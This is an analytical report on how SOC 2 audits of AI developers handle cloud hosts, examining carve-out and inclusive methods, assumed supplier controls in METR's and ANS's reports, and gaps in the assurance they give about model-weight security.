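Under the 2008 draft, auditors would have to refuse an engagement if its scope was so limited that the report was unlikely to be useful "to user entities and their auditors". This test is poorly suited to judging the security of model weights, because a stolen model might harm many people who never bought the service. A report could omit everything the public would want to know about the weights and still be acceptable, as long as customers found it useful.

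## The supplier controls a carved-out report assumes

The system description usually includes a short table of the complementary subservice organization controls (CSOCs) that the developer assumes its carved-out host has in place. This may be the most useful table in the report for a reader who cares about model weights, because it shows what the auditor assumed. If it lists only guards and locks, the auditor has concluded that these and the developer's own controls would be enough, and the reader can ask whether that is plausible.

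### What counts as a CSOC

Kahn Litwin's *Moving from SSAE 16 to SSAE 18 Part 2* defines a CSOC as a control that is necessary for the company's objectives and that management, when designing its system, assumed the supplier would implement. The host's checks on its own payroll are not a CSOC, because the developer doesn't need them. If the developer needs a control at the host but never thought about it, management made no assumption to write down. The control is then missing from the table, and readers can't tell whether it was overlooked or unnecessary.

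Complementary user entity controls (CUECs) are the controls a company assumes its customers operate. Iterative's *A Type 2 Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2024) has separate headings for CUECs (description criterion 6) and CSOCs (criterion 7). *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), from ANS, a cloud and managed services company in Manchester, lists seven CUECs, including that customers report compromised accounts immediately and name the people who may approve changes to security settings. METR lists no CUECs, saying it can keep its commitments without any customer controls.

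A company can rely on a supplier's controls while also having to operate controls that the supplier assumes. For example, METR is an AWS customer, so it has to operate any CUECs AWS sets, while AWS is supposed to operate METR's CSOCs.

A CSOC also differs from the host's actual control and from the contract between the two companies. For example, the CSOC might be a statement in the developer's report that the host destroys disks that held confidential data. The actual control might be that technicians shred failed disks on site and a supervisor matches the serial numbers against an inventory. The contract might contain a promise to destroy the disks, which the developer could enforce in court.

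Any of the three can exist without the others. The host may never have read the developer's report. Its technicians might skip a step that the contract requires, or shred every disk even though the contract doesn't require it. ANS writes that it and its supplier, Microsoft Azure, set out their responsibilities in written contracts, and METR has a control requiring written agreements with vendors that include security commitments. An auditor who finds such an agreement learns what the supplier promised. For model weights, the right to sue is a poor substitute for the control, because a court can award damages but can't retrieve every copy.

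### How companies write the list

A CSOC names only a type of control, and the auditors of METR and ANS both wrote that "the description does not disclose the actual controls at the subservice organization".

ANS's report shows the difference well because ANS also runs its own data centers. Visitors there give an access code at the gate, show government identification, have their picture taken and carry a radio-tagged card, and an engineer stays with them throughout. ANS lists only "security verification and check-in" for people who need temporary access to Azure's data centers.

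But some of ANS's other entries for Azure are specific. One is a quarterly review of physical access by the "Datacenter Management team", which sounds like a control from Azure's own report. In *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a guide from the compliance software company Strike Graph, Lorraine tells companies to look up the supplier's controls in its SOC 2 report and copy or summarize them. ANS may have done something similar. The extra detail helps readers know what to look for in Azure's report. But it is not evidence that Azure does the quarterly review, because ANS's auditor, A-LIGN, did not evaluate Azure's controls.

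Each entry has to refer to a trust services criterion. Lorraine's method is to look for criteria that none of the company's own controls address, because a supplier may be doing that work. A company in the cloud will usually have no control of its own for CC6.4, on physical access, and a company that outsources all its software development will have none for CC8, on changes to the system.

This method works for criteria that a company has handed over entirely, but it can miss those the company shares with its supplier. For CC6.1, which covers access through software, a developer will have plenty of its own controls, such as passwords and encryption, so it won't find a blank. But it still needs the host's software to stop another customer on the same server from reading the weights in memory. The accounting firm Wipfli gives a better test in *What are complementary subservice organization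 controls, and why do they matter?*, where a company relies on the supplier if the supplier manages "all or a portion of the controls".

The auditor does have to check the list. According to the AICPA's guide for auditors, excerpted in Unified Compliance's catalog entry *Determine if the audit assertion's in scope controls are reasonable*, the auditor evaluates whether the types of controls in the description are necessary in combination with the company's own, and considers what the two sets would achieve together if the supplier's controls worked. The auditor should therefore notice if the list leaves out something important, even though the auditor never looks at the supplier.

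Schneider Downs' *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls SOC Reports* adds that CSOCs need to be specific to the services provided. It also says that management may ask the auditor for examples from other companies' reports, which is practical but probably encourages companies with very different risks to publish similar lists. Linford & Co gives physical security and environmental protection of the servers as typical CSOCs for a cloud host, and many companies could copy those into their reports without much thought.

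### METR's two CSOCs

Developers restrict access to their own full reports, so METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is about the closest substitute an outsider can read. It is a good test of how much a reader can learn from a short list of assumed supplier controls.

METR's infrastructure table names 11 AWS services. They include rented virtual machines (EC2), file storage (S3), a database (DynamoDB), permission management (IAM), logging (CloudWatch) and a managed version of Kubernetes, the software that starts and stops programs across many machines. METR lists two CSOCs for all of this:

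- AWS maintains physical security over the data centers that host METR's infrastructure (CC6.4).
- AWS destroys the physical assets that host the production environment (CC6.5).

METR has four controls of its own under CC6.5, including certificates of destruction for devices it disposes of, and assigns only part of the criterion to AWS. It has no controls of its own under CC6.4, and explains in one sentence that AWS is responsible for the criterion because METR contracts with AWS for the physical security of its production systems. This is consistent with the AICPA's rule, which Moss Adams describes, that a company can't mark such a criterion as not applicable.

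AWS's controls still don't quite cover CC6.4. The criterion's points of focus in AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) mention office spaces and work areas as well as data centers, and AWS doesn't control access to the places where METR's staff use their laptops. The points of focus are optional, and METR encrypts its portable devices, so the gap is probably minor.

#### The case that two are enough

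METR itself encrypts the stores that hold sensitive customer data, limits who can reach the encryption keys, and reviews everyone's access each quarter. Staff connect over an encrypted link, and METR installs critical security patches within three days. To protect information from outside partners, it has sometimes used client-side encryption, in which METR encrypts a file before sending it to the server. If METR also keeps the key, a thief at AWS who copies the stored file gets only scrambled data.

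One can also reasonably argue that most AWS services are tools, not controls. When METR sets a rule in IAM that only three people may open a folder, the rule is METR's control, and IAM is the software that enforces it. Every company assumes that its software and processors do roughly what the manufacturer claims, and a list of all such assumptions would be too long to be useful. On this view, METR needs to list only the jobs that AWS's staff do for it, most obviously guarding buildings and destroying disks.

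Insight Assurance, METR's auditor, accepted the list. METR also has less at stake than a frontier developer. Its platform sends requests to models through a proxy service and connects to the major AI providers, so a theft from METR's servers would more likely expose test results than a frontier model's weights.

#### What METR relies on without listing it

One way to test a list is to assume that every control on it and all of the company's own controls work, then look for a way the host could still cause a breach.

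METR could fail to meet its commitment to restrict access to confidential information even if the data center's physical security and METR's own access reviews worked as intended. Suppose an AWS engineer with remote administrative access to the physical servers copies confidential data from one of METR's virtual machines without authorization. The guards did their job, because the engineer never entered the building, and no disk is missing. METR's quarterly access review was also accurate, because the engineer isn't one of METR's users.

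AWS has its own controls against this, which may be very good. METR relies on them under CC6.1 and CC6.3, the criteria on access to software and data, but doesn't list them. Scytale, a compliance company, goes further in its example of AWS's controls, which includes restricting access to both physical and virtual servers and regularly reviewing who has that access.

Whether the risk of a rogue engineer is small enough for "reasonable assurance" depends on how AWS supervises its engineers, which Insight Assurance did not examine. Listing the assumption would be more transparent.

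The same goes for several other services. AWS has to keep METR's virtual machines separate from those of other customers. It has to patch the software behind the managed database and the managed Kubernetes service, which METR can't patch itself. AWS would also need to tell METR about a break-in on its side, because METR's own monitoring might not detect it. People at AWS carry out these controls, so the argument about tools doesn't apply to them.

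Two passages in METR's description make the short list harder to defend. The first makes AWS responsible for designing and configuring METR's architecture. If that is accurate, it is a bigger assumption than either CSOC, because one bad setting can expose a whole database. If METR's engineers do the configuring, as METR's change controls suggest, the sentence is wrong and METR should remove it.

METR also writes that it runs production on a "platform-as-a-service", whose provider puts "an effective firewall around all METR application containers" and automatically replaces containers that fail. METR doesn't name the provider in that passage. If it is AWS, the firewall looks like a third CSOC, under CC6.6, the criterion on threats from outside the system. If it is another company, METR may have a second subservice organization. But METR lists firewall controls of its own, so the provider may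 only supply the equipment that METR configures. A customer with something valuable on the platform should ask METR who the provider is and what part it plays in running the firewall.

On balance, listing two CSOCs is defensible for METR and in line with common practice, but readers have to learn about most of the dependence on AWS from the infrastructure table. The same two would be clearly inadequate for a developer that stores a frontier model's weights on rented machines.

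### Lists in other reports

ANS's list for Azure has five entries to METR's two, but it covers fewer kinds of controls. All five concern physical access to the data center: procedures to restrict it, check-in for visitors, the quarterly review, devices such as card readers and locked cabinets, and 24-hour security staff. ANS assigns them to both CC6.4 and CC7.2, which deals with monitoring for signs of attack. The list has no entry for destroying disks.

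ANS's report also lists no supplier controls for access through software, although ANS relies heavily on Microsoft for that. ANS manages its employees' permissions through Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's login system, and its engineers reach customers' systems through a Microsoft tool called Azure Lighthouse. METR's report has much the same omission, though ANS is about 20 times METR's size and uses a different auditor and cloud provider.

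The location of the excluded services also needs checking. ANS excludes the services Azure provides at "the Azure East facilities", but says elsewhere that its main customer-management system is in Azure's UK data centers. These may be the same places, but if they are not, the report does not make clear which buildings the five controls are supposed to protect.

Some reports contain even less. OpenAI's 2022 report describes a yearly review of Azure's report but doesn't itemize any CSOCs.

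Management's assertion in minware (2025), a software company's report, depends on CSOCs, as in the other reports. It adds that the disposal controls under CC6.5 did not operate between October 2024 and September 2025 because no occasion for them arose. A company that rents its machines may go a whole year without disposing of any equipment. If it has also carved out the host, a report with a clean opinion contains no test of disposal by either company, even though the host may have scrapped thousands of disks that year.

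### The duty to monitor the supplier

A company that carves out its host still has to monitor the host's controls. According to Linford & Co, the company's own controls for this monitoring usually appear under CC9.2 in a SOC 2 report.

The AICPA's points of focus for CC9.2 indicate what thorough monitoring involves. The company sets requirements for the supplier, makes someone responsible for the relationship, assesses the supplier's performance, follows up on problems and has a procedure for ending the arrangement. It also considers the risks from its suppliers' own suppliers. This matters for AI developers because a company that rents out GPUs may lease its building from a landlord whose guards control physical access.

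METR has two controls under CC9.2. It makes written agreements with vendors, and it runs a program that includes an inventory of critical vendors, security and privacy requirements for them, and a review at least once a year. For AWS, METR's management reviews the SOC 2 report annually "or delegates this task". METR also says it monitors AWS's controls through its daily operations. These would reveal an outage, but it is hard to see how they could reveal a lapse in physical security, such as a guard no longer checking badges.

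Linford & Co say most companies prefer to rely on the supplier's report, and explain why the alternatives are difficult with a large supplier. The supplier may not answer a questionnaire, and answers alone generally don't establish that controls work. It may also have no staff available for site visits. An audit by the customer would be highly effective but is unrealistic for most customers.

Linford & Co want a customer reviewing a supplier's report to keep a written record of the report's period and scope, the auditor's opinion, any deficiencies and what the customer concluded about them. The customer should also confirm that the report covers the CSOCs, and match the supplier's CUECs to its own controls.

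For METR, the reviewer would check that AWS's report covers all 11 services, find AWS's controls for physical access and for destroying equipment, and read the test results for both. The reviewer would then go through the jobs that AWS leaves to customers and check that somebody at METR does each one. AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) announces reports on 188 services for April 2025 to March 2026. That period includes the date of METR's report, 1 August 2025, but it ended months after Insight Assurance signed, so METR's review for the audit must have used something earlier. Most readers of METR's report can't repeat this review, because AWS requires a non-disclosure agreement for its SOC 2 report, according to AWS's *SOC FAQs*.

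This kind of review also makes omissions from the list more serious. A reviewer who looks up two CSOCs in AWS's report will read about buildings and disks, but the procedure doesn't require the reviewer to look for AWS's controls over remote access by its engineers.

#### What the auditor tests

The customer's auditor examines how the customer monitors the supplier, not the supplier itself. METR's report is type 1, so Insight Assurance considered only how METR had designed that monitoring and did not test whether anyone at METR reviews AWS's report each year.

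ANS's type 2 report, for example, states that management obtains and reviews vendors' audit reports and questionnaires to evaluate how effective the vendors' controls are. To test this, A-LIGN inspected the questionnaires for a sample of third parties and noted no exceptions. The entry doesn't name those third parties, so a reader can't tell whether Azure was among them. Even if it was, the inspection would show only that ANS had Azure's questionnaire, and would provide no direct evidence about Azure's guards.

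Elsewhere in the same report, A-LIGN checked whether employees had acknowledged the staff handbook that year and found that none of the 25 in its sample had. This lapse is trivial for security, but A-LIGN tested for it and reported it. If Azure's managers had skipped all four quarterly reviews of data center access, A-LIGN's tests would not have detected it, even though that would matter far more to anyone with secrets on the machines.

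### What a fuller list could look like

The table below is a constructed example, not taken from any company's report. The developer in it runs a frontier model on GPUs rented from a cloud host, with the weights encrypted on disk and decrypted in memory while the model is in use. The lists from METR and ANS give only a control and a criterion, so the third column adds evidence that would show the control operating.

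| Control the developer assumes at the host | Criterion | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorized staff and escorted visitors can enter the rooms that hold the GPU servers | CC6.4 | Door records for those buildings, compared with the list of approved people |
| The host erases or destroys every disk that held weights before it leaves the secure area | CC6.5 | An inventory of disks by serial number, matched to records of erasure or destruction |
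| The host's engineers can't log in to the developer's servers or read their memory without specific, recorded approval | CC6.1, CC6.3 | A list of everyone with such access, and a sample of logins traced to approvals |
| The host keeps customers' workloads apart and clears GPU memory before another customer uses the chip | CC6.1 | Attempts by independent testers to read another customer's data, and checks of memory after a handover |
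| The host's key system releases the decryption key only to machines the developer has approved | CC6.1 | Logs of key releases, and a test request from an unapproved machine |
| The host approves and tests changes to the low-level software that controls the servers | CC8.1 | Change records, and a comparison of the installed software with the approved version |
| The host detects break-ins that affect the developer's servers and reports them within an agreed time | CC7.2, CC7.4 | Past incident records with the time of each notice, and the results of a drill |

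METR's two CSOCs correspond to the first two rows. The other five rows concern people and software that can access the weights without anyone removing a disk from the building.

A real developer would have to adapt the list. If it rents whole servers and installs all the software above the hardware, the host has less to do to keep customers apart, though it still has to clear the machines between tenants. If the developer holds the decryption keys in its own system, the control in the fifth row becomes mostly the developer's, and the developer's auditor can test it.

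A developer relies on its host for all seven assumptions, whether or not it lists them. Listing seven rather than two may look worse, since the auditor's conclusion then depends on more conditions, but the longer list gives the developer's staff more to check in the host's report each year and gives customers precise questions to ask.

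## What the inclusive method requires and why it is rare with large cloud providers

In an inclusive type 2 report, the auditor gives reasonable assurance that both the developer's controls and the host's controls worked. If both did, the developer kept its commitments, provided its customers did their part.

An inclusive report is much better for someone worried about the security of model weights. But to get one, the developer has to persuade its cloud provider to let the developer's auditor examine the provider's controls.

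### What the host has to do

The AICPA's 2018 guide covers the choice of method in paragraphs 2.12 to 2.16, the duties of the supplier's management in 2.28, and the planning of an inclusive examination in 2.96 to 2.103. In outline, the work goes like this:

1. The host agrees to take part. Schneider Downs advises management to settle the method before the reporting period begins.
2. The developer and the host prepare the description together. It has to make clear which company operates each control, and Linford & Co adds that it should cover any relevant suppliers the host itself uses.
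3. The host's management signs an assertion about its own services and controls, which appears in the report after the developer's assertion.
4. The auditor tests the host's controls and lists the results with the developer's.
5. The host's management signs a representation letter, which goes to the auditor.

In the fourth step, according to the PCAOB, the auditor may carry out procedures at the supplier or test the company's own controls over the supplier's work. The choice matters for model weights. An auditor can learn whether the host destroyed a failed disk by following it from the server to the shredder, but checking how the developer supervises its host reveals little more than a carve-out would. Readers of an inclusive report can see which kind of test the auditor relied on from the tests it describes.

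The representation letter is probably the hardest document for a large host to sign. The international standard for SOC 1-type reports, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3402 Updated 2022* (2022), shows roughly what the letter contains. The signatory confirms that it gave the auditor all the relevant information and access the parties agreed on, and that it disclosed all known fraud that may affect customers, design deficiencies and cases where controls did not operate as described. Under the inclusive method, these requirements extend to the supplier's services. If a company won't reaffirm its assertion or confirm that it provided the information, the auditor has to disclaim, or decline to give, an opinion.

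The auditor must also be independent of both companies. According to a Journal of Accountancy article on compliance software, the same principle applies to the makers of such tools if they count as a "responsible party" in the examination. The independence requirement could rule out some firms when the cloud provider is a hyperscaler. Large accounting firms often sell consulting work built on hyperscalers' products, and a firm with such a business relationship would have to check whether it could accept the engagement.

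An inclusive report is expensive. Linford & Co likens it to two SOC reports in one, and Cohen & Co, an accounting firm, compares it to merging the separate reports of two entities. The auditor also takes on more risk. Fieldguide, which sells software to audit firms, writes that inclusive engagements are rated riskier than carve-outs in peer review, in which accountants inspect one another's work.

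### How the opinion differs

A search found no published inclusive reports covering a hyperscaler or any other host. The PCAOB's model opinion, written for a bank's trust department and its data processor, provides wording for an inclusive opinion. It predates SOC 2 but clearly shows how an inclusive opinion differs from a carve-out.

The opening sentence of the model report names both companies, and the auditor says it examined the controls of both. The model report omits the sentence that excludes the supplier, and it has no equivalent of the "we have not evaluated" in OneTrust's carved-out report on its compliance software. It keeps only the condition about customers, because the auditor has not performed any procedures on the customers' controls.

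In the model, the trust company's management chose the control objectives, so the auditor judged the data processor against a list written by its customer. A host would face a similar problem in a SOC 2 examination, where the AICPA sets the criteria but the auditor applies them to the developer's commitments. Suppose a developer promises to destroy every failed disk within a day, and its host normally takes a month. The host's procedure may be adequate for its other customers, but the auditor would have to report that it doesn't support the developer's promise.

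The other detail is that the intended readers are the trust company's management, its customers and their auditors. The model doesn't list the processor's management or the processor's other customers, although the report includes the processor's controls. A hyperscaler in the same position would have details of its security in a document that another company distributes.

### Including one supplier and carving out another

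Management chooses a method for each supplier, so a developer that rents GPUs from a small cloud company with no SOC 2 report and keeps backups with AWS could include the small company and carve out AWS. The auditor's opinion would then cover the controls at the developer and the GPU company, and G would depend only on AWS's controls and the customers' own.

The supplier that is easiest for a developer to include is not always the most important one. If the GPU company leases its building, the auditor could test how the building is guarded only if the landlord cooperated too. Readers of an inclusive report still have to check which suppliers' controls the auditor tested.

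Companies often carve out even smaller suppliers that they might have included. Prog Leasing (2026), a lease-to-own company, uses AWS for cloud hosting and Flexential for data center and cloud operations. Its report for July 2024 to June 2025 depends on complementary controls at both. Schneider Downs considers a carve-out appropriate when the supplier's own SOC report covers the services in question.

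#### Changing the method partway through

Linford & Co describes a financial technology startup that began with the inclusive method to show its customers the whole chain of controls. But its cloud provider did not support testing by third parties, and the provider's own SOC report was too general to rely on. The startup had to switch to the carve-out method midway and strengthen its own monitoring.

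Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the international standard, a company may have reasonable grounds for switching from the inclusive method to a carve-out if it can't arrange for the auditor to get access to a supplier. But it may not have reasonable grounds for dropping control objectives because the auditor was likely to criticize them.

The two situations could be hard to tell apart. If early tests at a host went badly and the host then stopped cooperating, the developer could truthfully say that it had lost access. The auditor would know the history and should be suspicious, but a customer reading the finished report might see only an ordinary carve-out.

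### Why hyperscalers are unlikely to agree

Schellman's *Which SOC Method Should You Use?* (2022) reports from two decades of audit work that companies rarely choose the inclusive method. Those that do usually have a smaller supplier without a SOC report for customers to review. Schellman explains that suppliers don't want the trouble and expense of joining a customer's audit when they already have their own. This explanation fits hyperscalers well, because they are large and have their own SOC reports.

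If 1,000 customers each sent an auditor to the same data center for one day a year, the host would have an average of four outside auditors in the building every working day, assuming about 250 working days a year. Each would need a badge check, an escort and someone to pull records. The host would have a security objection as well as a cost objection, because it would regularly be letting outsiders into rooms it is supposed to keep them out of.

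For each developer's audit, the host would also have to agree on a description with that developer, match the developer's reporting period, and sign a separate assertion and representation letter. Each report would disclose details of the host's defenses to another set of readers, some of whom might work for competitors.

Developers also have a reason not to push for the inclusive method. Schellman asks companies considering it whether they are ready to report exceptions at the supplier and answer customers' questions about them. If Azure's staff had let a visitor in without an escort, an OpenAI report that included Azure could list the lapse among its test results. OpenAI would then have to explain to customers a lapse that it didn't cause and might not be able to correct.

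These arguments are convincing for a typical customer, which shares servers with other customers and accounts for very little of the host's revenue, but less so for a company that rents an entire building of GPUs.

### Why a frontier developer might do better

Some clusters, such as the Project Rainier machines that AWS built for Anthropic, have only one tenant or one main tenant. If a single developer uses the hardware, no other customers' auditors need to examine it, so the host can admit one audit team a year without much disruption.

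Linford & Co says that the choice of method depends partly on a company's leverage over its provider, and that most smaller companies lack this leverage. But a developer that commits to spending billions of dollars on one host could refuse to sign the contract until the host accepted an inclusive examination.

According to Linford & Co, the AICPA considers the inclusive method easier to use if the companies are related parties or have agreed in advance, by contract, to a combined description. Under the stricter international standard, the method is generally feasible "only if" one of those conditions holds. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in AI developers that they also host. An investment doesn't necessarily make two companies related parties in the accounting sense, but any developer and host can sign such a contract if both are willing.

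Customers could also push for the inclusive method. Fieldguide mentions contracts with a clause such as "no carve-out of subservice controls", which leaves the inclusive method as the obvious option. A government department buying a model for sensitive work could ask for that clause. Fieldguide also argues that a carve-out is harder to defend the more the system depends on the supplier, since a description that leaves the supplier out may not present the system fairly. Schneider Downs makes the milder point that leaving out an extensive service can make a report less useful.

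By that reasoning, a model that runs entirely on rented GPUs seems like a strong candidate for the inclusive method. In practice, auditors accept carve-outs for companies that operate almost entirely in the cloud, including METR. The argument about fair presentation therefore seems unlikely to compel a developer to use the inclusive method, although the argument about usefulness still applies.

An AI developer may struggle to get a hyperscaler to agree to an examination under the inclusive method. When GPUs are scarce, the hyperscaler has bargaining power too, and a developer racing to train its next model will probably use its own leverage to negotiate price, delivery dates and electricity before audits. The hyperscaler may also worry that if it accepts one examination, other large tenants will ask for the same. These contracts can run for years, so a developer that signed without an audit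 clause may have to wait for a renewal or a big expansion to raise the matter again.

These replies don't rule out inclusion for a dedicated cluster, but they suggest that it will happen only if a developer strongly wants it from early on, or if a major customer or a regulator insists.

### One dedicated training cluster

Suppose a developer insists on the inclusive method. It rents 50,000 GPUs in one building from a hyperscaler to train a model it hasn't released, and no other customer has access to the machines. The two companies agree to a twelve-month inclusive type 2 examination that covers only this cluster on the host's side.

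The developer would first have to include the cluster in the system its report describes and have a commitment that covers the model weights. Otherwise, the auditor might examine the whole data center without asking about the weights.

With those conditions met, the auditor could test controls that a carve-out excludes, such as how the host destroys failed disks. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights, so that training can resume after a crash. At eight GPUs to a server, the cluster has 6,250 servers. If each server has eight disks and 1% of the disks fail in a year, the host has to destroy 500 disks that year. A single disk might hold only a fragment of a checkpoint, but the developer would presumably want the host to account for every disk.

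How much the auditor learns depends on how many disks the auditor checks. If five of the 500 disappeared and the auditor tried to trace 25 chosen at random to destruction records, the chance that the sample included any of the missing five would be only about 23%. With just 500 disks, the auditor could instead compare the full list of serial numbers with the destruction records and find all five, assuming the records are honest. Both the PCAOB's text and the international standard require the auditor to state whether a test used a sample or every item, so the reader would know which method the auditor used.

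Drawing the boundary around the cluster is a bigger difficulty. A hyperscaler runs its data centers with central teams and software, and even a building with a single tenant relies on many of them. The table gives a plausible division for this imaginary cluster, but the exact line would depend on how the host had built its systems.

| Protection | What the auditor could test at the cluster | What could remain in shared systems |
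|---|---|---|
| Physical entry | Door records and visitor escorts for the building | The central office that vets staff and issues badges |
| Disposal of disks | Failed disks, traced to destruction records | An off-site depot that destroys disks for many data centers |
| Remote access by the host's engineers | Logins to the cluster's servers, with the approval for each | The login system that engineers use across the company |
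| Encryption keys | Which of the cluster's machines received a key | A key service that also serves other customers |
| Low-level server software | The versions installed on the cluster | The team that writes and signs updates for every data center |
| Detection of break-ins | Alerts from the cluster and notices sent to the developer | The security team that watches the host's whole network |

The middle column would be a real improvement for the first two rows, which concern people and objects in one place, but it is less reassuring for the rows below them. An intruder who took over the host's login system could appear in the cluster's records as an engineer with proper approval. An intruder who could sign a software update might reach the servers' memory without logging in to them. The auditor could test the cluster thoroughly and find no exceptions, yet be unable to see either attack.

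If the two companies widened the examination to include the shared systems, the developer's auditor would examine controls that protect every customer of the hyperscaler, and the objection about 1,000 auditors would again apply in full.

Alternatively, they could treat the part of the host that runs the shared systems as a separate supplier and carve it out. There is some basis for this, since a service organization can be a segment of a larger company, but the auditor would have to accept the division. P would then split in two. The auditor would vouch for the controls at the cluster, while those in the shared systems would remain an assumption. A reader would need the hyperscaler's own report for evidence about the shared systems.

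The examination would also be limited to the training cluster. When training ends, the developer copies the weights to the machines that will answer users' requests. Those machines may belong to a different host in a different country, and a thief could wait to steal the copy stored there.

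## Whether the cloud provider's own SOC 2 report fills the gap

Companies that carve out a cloud provider usually point to the provider's own SOC 2 report. If one accounting firm gave the developer a clean opinion and another gave the provider one, the two reports together seem to cover everything. On this reasoning, the developer's report supports the claim that the developer met its commitments if the provider's controls worked, the provider's report supports the claim that those controls worked, and the reader can conclude that the developer met its commitments.

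The argument needs five premises:

1. The provider's report covers the services and sites that hold the model weights.
2. It covers the same period as the developer's report.
3. The provider's controls match the CSOCs that the developer assumed.
4. The developer performs the CUECs that the provider sets for its customers.
5. The reader can obtain both reports.

### What the providers disclose

According to Google Cloud's *SOC 3* page, a SOC 3 report has the same scope as the related SOC 2 report. The public SOC 3 report is therefore a fair guide to what the auditor examined. Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3* page gives the timetable for Azure.

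Two older reports, both covering October 2023 to September 2024, contain more detail. AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024) is public. Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 Report* on Azure is restricted, but another company has posted a copy on its website.

CoreWeave, one of the smaller GPU clouds, has a large contract with OpenAI. Its *Trust Center* displays a SOC 2 Type II badge and lets visitors request the detailed documents.

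The table shows the position in early December 2026. The latest periods for Google Cloud and Azure follow from their published timetables.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest twelve-month period | To 31 March 2026 | To 31 July 2026 | To 30 September 2026 | Not public |
| Services in scope | 188 | About 210 | Listed in the SOC 2 report and online | Not public |
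| Regions | 31 in the 2023–24 report | Not on its SOC 3 page | 60 in the 2023–24 report | Not public |
| GPUs and custom chips | In scope as features of EC2, unless AWS excludes them | Compute Engine is in scope, with no separate entry for Google's own chips | Readers must check the service list | Not public |
| Suppliers carved out | The 2023–24 overview discusses vendors and subprocessors | Not on its SOC 3 page | "N/A" in the 2023–24 report | Not public, though it leases data center space |
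| Controls left to customers | On AWS's website and in its customer agreement | Not on its SOC 3 page | At the end of the SOC 2 report | Under a shared responsibility model |

### The services and sites

A developer that rents GPUs from AWS will mostly use EC2 for the machines and S3 for storage, and both are in scope. AWS's list of covered services has no separate entry for GPUs or for Trainium, AWS's own AI chip, because customers rent both through EC2. AWS says on its scope page that generally available features of a listed service are in scope unless it excludes them, and that they are "reviewed and tested at the next opportunity for assessment". A new kind of chip can therefore be in scope for months before an auditor examines it. The rule also doesn't cover hardware that AWS supplies to one developer before making it generally available, and frontier developers are the most likely to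 get such hardware.

Google Cloud's list includes Compute Engine, its service for renting virtual machines, but has no entry for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. TPUs may well come under Compute Engine, but a developer that trains its models on them should ask Google to confirm this.

Some Google products also have their own SOC 3 reports. One is Bare Metal HSM, which concerns hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that store encryption keys. A developer that kept the encryption keys for its model weights there would need a second report from Google. Three products, including the file storage service Google Cloud NetApp Volumes, appear both on the main list and among those with separate reports, so a customer can't tell from the main list alone which report to read.

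#### When the service is in scope but the model may not be

AWS's 2023–24 report covered Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS sells access to Claude and other models. But AWS added that the foundation models it offers through Bedrock "are not included in the design of the controls".

The sentence may mean only that AWS doesn't vouch for what the models write. Read literally, it could also exclude controls meant specifically to protect the models, including their weights. AWS's general storage and server controls presumably still apply to the model files. Anthropic's own report covers the system it runs for direct customers, so a reader can't rely on either report to cover the copy of Claude in Bedrock.

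AWS's SOC 2 report fills the gap better for weights that a developer keeps in its own AWS account. AWS defines customer content as software, data and other material that a customer transfers to it "for processing, storage, or hosting" in connection with its account. Model weights in a developer's S3 folder fit this definition, so AWS's commitments to restrict access to customer content apply to them. It is less clear that these commitments apply to weights a developer has supplied for AWS to sell, so the same audit could treat two identical copies of a model on AWS's machines differently.

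#### New and unusual sites

AWS's 2023–24 report lists 31 regions, each a group of data centers, so the list doesn't show whether a particular building was in scope. Two of the regions, Calgary and Tel Aviv, came into scope only on 15 February 2024, four and a half months into the period. According to AWS's *SOC* page, new regions enter the reports "at the next available review cycle", so a developer that hosts a model in a new region may have to wait for an audit of the site.

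AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened to customers in January 2026 and is separate from all other AWS regions, has its own SOC 2 report. AWS says the report covers the design and implementation of controls, which suggests that it is a type 1 report and therefore weaker evidence than the main AWS report.

On 2 December 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* announced that customers can run Claude in their own data centers, on AWS equipment called AI Factories. If a bank does this, its data center isn't an AWS region, and the bank would presumably employ the guards. Some of the physical protection of Claude's weights could then depend on the bank, and neither Anthropic's auditor nor AWS's has any obvious reason to visit the bank's data center.

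### The period

In an invented example, a developer's type 2 report covers 1 January to 31 December 2026, and its auditor signs in February 2027. The provider's latest report covers 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, so the two periods overlap for 273 days. For the other 92 days of the developer's period, from October to December, the developer's auditor assumes that the provider's controls worked, but no auditor has yet reported on them.

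A reader can usually close this gap by waiting for the provider's next report. AWS and Azure each issue a twelve-month report every six months, so each day is covered by two successive reports. The next one would run to 31 March 2027 and include the missing 92 days. Microsoft takes about six weeks to publish, so its report would appear in mid-May. AWS takes nine or ten weeks, so its report would appear in early June. Neither would be available to a bank that had to decide in March whether to buy the developer's service.

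Google Cloud issues its main reports quarterly, so the gap can be shorter. Its report for the period ending 31 October 2026 is due in late December and would leave a 61-day gap in the same example.

OpenAI's report covers a period that ended on 30 June 2026. The latest report AWS has announced runs to 31 March, 91 days earlier, and the next is due around the start of December. Azure's report to 30 September should already be out. It covers the last nine months of OpenAI's period, and a reader would need Azure's previous report for the first three. So even when a provider's reports cover all of OpenAI's period, the reader may need two of them.

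#### Bridge letters

Cloud providers offer bridge letters to cover the days after a report ends. Microsoft issues one in the first week of each quarter for the previous three months, so its January letter would cover exactly the 92 days in the example. AWS updates its version, the "SOC Continued Operations Letter", every month. Google Cloud issues no bridge letters for its SOC 3 reports and refers customers to the letters for its SOC 2 reports.

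A bridge letter is a statement by the provider's management, typically that the company knows of no material change to its controls since the last report. No accounting firm tests the controls for the letter or gives an opinion on it.

The letter still has some value, because a provider that lied to thousands of customers would take a serious legal and commercial risk, and it should mention any large change it knows about. But management can't disclose a lapse it hasn't noticed, and finding such lapses is one of the main reasons to hire an auditor. If a supervisor stopped reviewing the list of badge holders in October and nobody noticed, the January letter could be honest and still give customers the wrong impression.

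CoreWeave doesn't publish its report's period, so an outsider can't calculate the gap. It is also closing an older platform, CoreWeave Classic, on 9 December 2026. If a developer had stored weights there, the reader would want a report that covers CoreWeave until it erases the last disk, which could be well after customers lose access.

### The assumed controls

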